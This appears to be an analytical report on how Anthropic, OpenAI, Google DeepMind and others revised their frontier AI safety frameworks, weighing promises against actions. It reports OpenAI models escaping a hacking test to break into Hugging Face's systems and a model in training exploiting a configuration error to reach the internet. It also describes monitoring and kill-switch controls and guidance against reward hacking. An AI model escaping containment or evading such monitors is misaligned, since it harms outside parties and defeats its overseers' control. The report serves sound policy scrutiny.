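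In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their overall level of safety and delay until it does. If even one of those competitors can't make the argument, this provision doesn't require Anthropic to delay. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and version 3.1 made clearer that it is free to do so.

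### What it added

The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Earlier documents focused on what a model could do. A Risk Report must also explain how someone might use those abilities to cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are meant to prevent this, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must report the absolute level of risk even when it thinks rivals' models make its own contribution small.

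If that small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to seek regulation. This procedure is more demanding than the one for the old exception for rivals, but it applies to a much more common situation.

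The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making sure models do not cause harm of their own accord) and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them. It can change the goals but says it will try not to make them easier simply because it has failed to reach them.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. It need not delay a model in the meantime. This could help good practice spread, but a rival has to act first, and the promise does not cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival.

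The four revisions since then have strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. Version 3.2 strengthened the check on management by letting the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report. But it also narrowed access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, which Anthropic attributed to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, so this change weakened a check on its discretion over what to redact.

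### Anthropic's reasons

The policy's main justification is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers, so one developer cannot achieve alone what all of them could together. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

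Version 2.2 already had an exception for such a situation. If Anthropic was worried that a reckless rival might overtake a company that had stopped, it could have waited until a rival was about to do so and then used the exception. The collective action argument therefore supports some exception for rivals, but it does not by itself explain why the company gave up its default promise.

Anthropic's other reasons explain that better. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the risk was neither clearly low nor clearly high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk was a poor argument for persuading other companies and governments to do the same. Meanwhile, the US government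 had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

A single company might also be unable to implement the highest safeguards. RAND's top security level would stop priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND considers this level currently unachievable and thinks reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Admitting the problem openly was more honest than weakening the definitions. But a promise to stop until a model is safe matters most when the necessary safeguards do not exist, so a defender of the old policy would expect their impossibility to trigger a pause.

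Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, argued for the rewrite. He now regards the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake and prefers ambitious goals, partly because of the incentive that hard commitments create. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold would stop a company's work, everyone who interprets the evidence has a reason to decide that it hasn't, and the more ambiguous the evidence, the easier that is. A company that can declare a threshold reached without having to stop may be more candid about it.

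### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had broken the old rule. But he argues that the company still broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other in future. He sees this as a harm even if the promises were mistaken and were never hard commitments.

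Much of the dispute is over whether Anthropic had presented the promise as unconditional. The opening summary of version 2.2 mentions no exception, and Anthropic now describes the earlier policy as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But anyone who read the clause on rivals would have known that the company might lower its safeguards. The policy was also always voluntary, and the board could amend it.

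The charge against Anthropic still holds despite the clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards after a specific event. Anthropic did not claim in February that the event had happened, and it withdrew the rule instead of using the exception. The pause commitment was conditional in its wording and never legally binding, but it was a stronger promise than the one that replaced it, and in its own summaries the company encouraged readers to take it as firm.

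In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic writes the "strong argument" for safety, decides whether it is strong enough and can change the policy at any time. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until then, readers have to trust Anthropic's own judgment, even though it has just withdrawn its earlier promise.

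Mowshowitz also cites a commenter called aysja, who responds to Karnofsky's point about incentives. Aysja argues that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, that is evidence against letting companies govern themselves. Both start from the same weakness, but Karnofsky concludes that the promise to pause should be dropped, while aysja concludes that someone else should measure the capabilities.

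The debate returned in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively and clashing with the Pentagon over military use. These decisions are good evidence that the company sometimes gives up money for safety, but they do not answer the complaint about version 3, which is that Anthropic no longer gives outsiders a stated condition under which it would stop.

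### Whether existing safeguards fell

Version 3 kept the ASL-3 requirements already in force for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them. Its classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers, must be at least as robust as the first generation it used for ASL-3. The company says it may change specific measures if the replacements are at least as strong, and that it will publish updates in its Risk Reports.

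Two earlier revisions also reduced Anthropic's commitments. Version 2.0 removed the ASL-2 duty to protect against distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs), and the May 2025 revision narrowed the security standard before Anthropic first applied it. Neither change shows that Anthropic removed a protection it already had in place, but almost all the evidence about its actual safeguards comes from the company itself. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the safeguards worked.

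What fell in February was the level that Anthropic would have had to reach next.

### Roadmap goals and Risk Reports

By October 2026 Anthropic had reported completing at least three goals on its Roadmap. In April it said it had launched "moonshot" research projects on security and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were modest, since launching a project does not require it to succeed. The company then replaced the moonshot goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way.

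The third goal was harder. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding ways around its classifiers, and it wanted an internal method that would find at least as much as all the participants combined. When it set the goal in February, it was only moderately confident that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal does seem to have produced useful work even though there was no penalty for missing it, but Anthropic graded the result itself.

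Under its old policy, Anthropic produced reports on individual models but no regular account of the company's overall risk. The first Risk Report appeared with version 3.0 in February, and another followed in August. The August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about dangerous misalignment as numbered claims, each with its own evidence, so a reader who disagrees can identify which step seems wrong. It also includes a section on limitations and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

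METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. It published its findings in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its research threshold by then, which Anthropic had not concluded.

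### The research threshold in November 2026

The disagreement depended on Anthropic's definition of the threshold, which the company had by then revised more than once. The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, meaning that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two.

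For example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, growth of about 81-fold in one year would count as doubling the pace. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

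Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, made the threshold harder to reach by adding that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that the trend might continue unchanged if other factors kept cancelling out the help from AI. That is a reasonable account of the danger, but the revision changed the most disputed threshold in the policy a week before the date that the August report covered.

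In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that METR derived a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

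METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did not settle the matter either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, which helps explain why Anthropic's definition measures progress rather than productivity.

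Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the study and the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

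This somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument. In February, when crossing a research threshold would have brought new obligations, Anthropic said that its model fell short. In November, it declared that a higher threshold had been reached, based partly on a forecast. But the models had also improved a great deal, and an outside evaluator had just published its doubts, so the change in incentives may not explain the different conclusions.

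The declaration requires Anthropic to take several steps without waiting for rivals. It must complete its security projects, assess its models' alignment systematically and outperform its bug bounty participants. It must also record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from people and models. It must publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic can continue development while it does these things, whereas version 2.2 would have required stronger safeguards first, unless Anthropic invoked the exception for rivals.

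It is less clear whether the duties to delay apply. They require a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has said Mythos 5.2 does not qualify. A model the company expects imminently could trigger the first duty, but the filing does not identify the future models or give their arrival dates. Even then, the duty would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was voluntary.

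Outsiders can check only part of METR's work, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's publications and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a further report on where the company stands against its policy.

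## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and has replaced it only once, in April 2025. The new version dropped a category of risk and the fixed limit on how dangerous a released model could be, but added a duty to guard against misbehaving models used only inside the company. In February 2026, OpenAI interpreted that duty so narrowly that it excluded the first model it seemed to cover. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then tightened its practices and announced that it would rewrite the framework.

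### From scores to safeguards

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. It rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if all its ratings with safeguards were medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were all high or below.

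Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would meet that standard.

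Suppose a model without safeguards could help a biology undergraduate make a known pathogen. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would retest the model with its safeguards on, and could release it if it now gave meaningful help only to experts, which counted as medium risk. Under the 2025 rule, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence that the safeguards work, such as how well the model's refusals withstand attack, and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. The remaining risk no longer has to stay below a defined level.

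OpenAI had a good reason to change the test. It called rerunning the same evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach", and a model trained to refuse can score low even if a simple trick would make it answer. But OpenAI could have kept the ceiling and improved how it tested models against it. Without a ceiling, an outsider can't point to a result that should have blocked a release.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
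|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | High or below with safeguards | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
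| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other times | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the ratings | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and they are feasible |
| Emergency drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | No longer a priority |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | Can justify weaker safeguards |

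The change log in version 2 covers the new levels, the drills and the provision on rivals, but omits the weaker wording on audits and the removal of the rule about doubling compute. OpenAI said it was now improving models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted that the new version came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company find a good balance.

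OpenAI also changed how it defines the levels. In 2023, a model was rated High if it could help an expert develop a novel biological or chemical threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI regarded this as an early sign of much worse threats. In the 2025 version, such a model reaches neither High nor Critical unless the threat is "highly dangerous", comparable to the most serious biological agents. The Critical level for AI research also became harder to reach. The 2023 version set it at fully autonomous research, and gave the example of a model that finds and confirms a way to halve the computing power needed for training. The 2025 version requires a superhuman research agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires only a doubling of the pace of progress.

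For cyberattacks, version 2 instead made the critical threshold easier to reach. In 2023, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which no attacker could plausibly do. Version 2 requires this only for many well-defended critical systems. Under both versions, a model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

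### Persuasion

The 2023 framework treated persuasion as a possible cause of catastrophe. A model would be rated "high" risk if it could change minds as effectively as someone who leads nationwide change, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI thought a critical model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy.

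In version 2, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) put this change in its headline. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

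This argument has some merit, because mass persuasion works gradually and is hard to measure, whereas the framework is about sudden disasters. But the other policies do not replace the rule that OpenAI dropped, which would have stopped it from releasing a model whose persuasive ability remained high. The rule was also getting close to blocking a release, because OpenAI had already rated its o1 model medium on persuasion, the highest rating that still allowed release.

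Nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards became "research categories". OpenAI promised to study these and develop tests, but set no thresholds that would stop a release.

### What became stricter

Version 2's main addition was rules for models that OpenAI had not released. The 2023 text defined deployment as release for outside use. Version 2 extends testing to significant agents (models that act on their own with software tools), even if only employees use them. When a model rated High for cyberattack capability goes into large-scale internal use, OpenAI must also protect against misalignment, in which the model pursues harm without a malicious user.

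OpenAI also became more specific about evidence. For each model that reaches a threshold, staff must write a report that identifies the ways severe harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and describes how effective the safeguards are and what risk remains. Capability tests must use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Version 2 also lists security controls for models at the High threshold, including regular outside security audits, and gives employees the right to request a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendations.

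These are improvements in how OpenAI reaches a decision. They do less to limit which decision it may reach.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

In both versions of the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board may reverse. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and both texts specify that it can't "filibuster", meaning that the leadership can act without it.

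Version 2 of the framework, from 2025, gives OpenAI's leadership more room for judgment. Under the earlier text, leadership had to decide whether a model met the limit of medium risk. Under version 2, it is responsible for "accepting any residual risks". The board is also promised less information. In 2023 OpenAI promised it a monthly report from a dedicated Preparedness team, and relevant documents without the board having to ask. Version 2 gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports, but it mentions no monthly report and gives the Preparedness team no role. OpenAI therefore broke no promise in the current text when it dissolved that team in July 2026.

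### The clause on rivals

Version 2 also introduced a rival-dependent clause. It applies if another developer has developed or released a model at High or Critical without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk if it meets these conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
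- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's exception at the time could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, and it did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival. OpenAI's clause is tighter on both counts. But OpenAI still judges the overall risk, and "more protective" sets no minimum, because a company can be slightly safer than a reckless rival and still be reckless. The facts may also be hard to confirm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal in which OpenAI complained that it had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

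Rivals can also affect the outcome less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this step publicly. If the group concludes that a model adds little to an existing danger, it could recommend release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

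### What version 2 obliges OpenAI to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, analysed version 2 of the framework using affordance theory, which comes from the study of design and describes how an object makes some actions easier and others harder. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. Coggins and colleagues asked whether each provision requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action, reserving "demand" and "refuse" for provisions that nobody can work around. They applied this scheme to the powers of the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee.

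One study compared version 2 of the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. It found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. In the remaining 18, which include discrimination, fraud and environmental harm, the framework only allows evaluation. It demands no evaluation in any category, because the chief executive decides who carries out the evaluations, what resources they get and whether they happen at all.

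Coggins and colleagues also concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and that it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if other developers do so.

The finding that version 2 requires nothing of OpenAI is correct, but it follows partly from the method. Any voluntary document will fail a test that requires it to be impossible to work around, because the company can ignore or rewrite it. The coverage figure calls for similar caution, because OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms and handles others, such as discrimination, elsewhere. The 2023 version already allowed the release of models rated medium risk, and OpenAI said it removed the "medium" label in version 2 because the label had made no practical difference. Its removal is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI encourages such releases.

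The analysis of who decides is more useful. It shows that where version 2 uses the word "require", someone can still waive the requirement, usually the chief executive, though the board may step in.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first serious test of version 2 concerned the new duty to protect against misaligned models. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the threshold on all three sets of tests: professional-level hacking competitions, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. The tests were easier than attacking a defended network, so OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached High, but it took the precaution because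 it could not rule this out.

It said it was "activating the associated safeguards". Version 2 lists four for this level:

1. Security controls that meet the High standard.
2. Safeguards against malicious users before outside release.
3. Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.
4. Contributions to better cyberdefence.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had not met the third. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the group's claim and adds that OpenAI acknowledged, deep in the system card, that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out, without human direction, a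 series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack.

In version 2, the phrase OpenAI relied on appears in the table column that describes the risk. According to that column, models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its ability to manage every other risk. The column listing the safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI argues that the safeguard exists to deal with that risk and so should apply only where the risk is present.

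OpenAI's table of research categories gives this some support. In it, the company says it will require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy is also at High or Critical for any tracked risk, which suggests that it generally had the combination in mind. But that rule already covers cyberattacks, so it is hard to see why OpenAI added a separate requirement for them unless it wanted that requirement to apply more widely. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the language was unambiguous.

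The appendix to version 2 further weakens OpenAI's case. It lists several ways to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously for long. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the duty by showing this for GPT-5.3-Codex. But according to Gallagher, OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy.

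The dispute is therefore about the burden of proof. The critics read the rule as requiring misalignment safeguards unless OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI read it as requiring them only once the model had shown autonomy, which is hard to establish without a good test. OpenAI had taken the opposite approach to hacking ability in the same document, treating the model as High because it could not rule High out.

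The critics have the better reading. OpenAI's interpretation had the same effect as adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the list of safeguards. If OpenAI had published that condition as an amendment, it would have had to list it among its changes, and anyone comparing versions would have seen that the trigger was narrower. OpenAI instead presented the condition as what it had always meant, so the April 2025 text did not change. No independent body could settle the dispute before or after the model's release.

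### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escaped models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as having High capability for cyberattacks, and a more capable unreleased model.

The incident reopened the February dispute. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, who argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later gave a partial explanation, saying the company had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,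 The Next Web, 2026).

Version 2 suggests effective monitoring of a model's actions as one of its misalignment safeguards. Accepting the critics' reading in February would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because the models were different, a company might not count a test as "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have chosen other safeguards. But a precautionary reading guards against this kind of underestimate, since it requires protection before anyone has established how autonomous a model is.

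Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical, at which point OpenAI had promised to halt development. But the definition of Critical refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder thought that might require a more serious type of flaw than the models had used. OpenAI did not say whether it thought the models had reached it, and promised a technical report.

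### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) meant to prepare models for release, and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

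OpenAI also began monitoring everything its most capable models produce, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, classifiers flag suspicious behaviour and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports that the monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing power. OpenAI said outside organisations would help revise the framework.

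In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the framework's Critical level. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and AFP reported that the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. "Expect" is weaker than "will", so this is not a clear breach. The instruction to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards is firmer. Whether OpenAI followed it depends on whether the stricter August controls count as a standard for Critical models, and version 2 contains no such standard to compare them with. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work, but it decided for itself which work could continue.

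On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it told British MPs "didn't refuse enough". Version 2 of the framework lists refusals among the safeguards a company can use to justify releasing a dangerous model, so the cancellation is at least consistent with it.

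### The rules of September and November

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. It advises developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, to attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, and to keep tamper-proof records of what models do. It also advises them to set a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called these its current best practices and expected them to change. The guidelines do not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company.

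OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, is broader and covers a model's research, internal use and public release. OpenAI says it now keeps the environments where it trains its most capable models off the live internet, behind several layers of isolation. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. The August target for an alarm is 30 minutes, so noticing a problem is likely to take much longer than stopping the model's output.

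Once a model enters internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Isolation then protects less, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and real-time monitoring. The disputed clause of version 2 covers this stage, and OpenAI's stated practice now looks much closer to what the Midas Project said the clause required.

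Neither text is a new version of the Preparedness Framework. In September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and it does not appear to have published one by early December. Version 2 therefore seems to remain in force. It contains the disputed wording and has no standard for models at the Critical level.

### Commitments or descriptions

The compulsory monitoring comes closest to a commitment, because it has a clear trigger (a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol) and a definite duty. An outsider could in principle establish that OpenAI had trained such a model without the monitoring. But while a change to the framework requires a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI announced this rule in an update on its work and can withdraw it without one.

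Most of the rest describes what OpenAI does now or hopes to do. The 35-second control is part of an existing system, and the company has not promised to stop a model at any particular result. OpenAI also says it is introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. In September it called them "an aspirational north star", which gives nobody grounds to complain if a safety case is weak.

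OpenAI's actions deserve more weight than the wording of these descriptions. It gave up computing power, training time and a finished model. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI describes the September pause as a competitive disadvantage. It has not said under what conditions it would make such sacrifices again, except in the rule on monitoring.

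The rewrite could change this by making the current practices conditions for training and release. Those conditions may still not be legally binding, because OpenAI uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law. Whether OpenAI followed a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework or a blog post would still depend mainly on its own willingness and interpretation.

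## Revisions at Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and outside measures of change

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks score highest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, at 34 and 33 per cent. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, which have also revised their frameworks, score between 16 and 21 per cent. The study, from the AI risk management group SaferAI, also estimates how much the companies could improve by copying one another and compares successive versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks.

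### How SaferAI scores a framework

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues score twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them and deciding how much risk to accept, reducing them, and governance. A framework that barely acknowledges a practice gets 10 per cent for it, and one that describes it reasonably well but leaves important gaps gets 50 per cent. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score.

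Cohere scores lowest, at 8 per cent, against a median of 18. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 51 per cent. It would copy its security measures from Amazon, which spends nearly three pages on them and names its encryption standards. It would also adopt G42's yearly outside audits, a board committee like OpenAI's or Naver's, and Anthropic's protection for staff who report breaches.

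So the frameworks have converged on similar headings, but not on the best text under each. The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company scores 75 per cent and the median is 20. Companies could close much of that gap by copying existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. In risk analysis, the imaginary company scores only 28 per cent, against a median of 17, because there is little to copy. None of the twelve frameworks sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suspect that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

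The 51 per cent figure probably makes the industry look a little better than it is. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so if the graders were sometimes too generous, it will tend to include their most generous mistakes. Also, nobody knows whether a practice that suits Amazon would work at Anthropic.

The study grades the text of each framework, checking whether a provision is present but not how good it is. A company can get a decent mark for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the figures are also inconsistent, so small differences in rank mean little. For example, G42's governance score is 38 per cent in the results but 42 per cent in the discussion. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has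 since replaced.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and replaced it in September with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). Stelling and colleagues list five changes between the two, all of which lowered the company's scores. The two texts support most of this, but they also contain changes not on the list, some that strengthen the framework and some that weaken it.

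In September, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced two cyberattack thresholds with a single one that has no numerical cutoff. Under version 2.0, from February, a model crossed one threshold if it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper, and the other if it drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. Under version 3.0, a model crosses the threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model that made high-impact attacks twenty times cheaper would plainly have crossed a threshold under version 2.0. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much extra harm would follow, and nobody outside the company could check that estimate against a stated figure.

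The threshold for speeding up AI research changed in a similar way. In version 2.0 the company gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress this much to one that "has been used" to do so, a change Stelling and colleagues do not mention. This makes the threshold much less useful as a warning, because the acceleration has to happen first.

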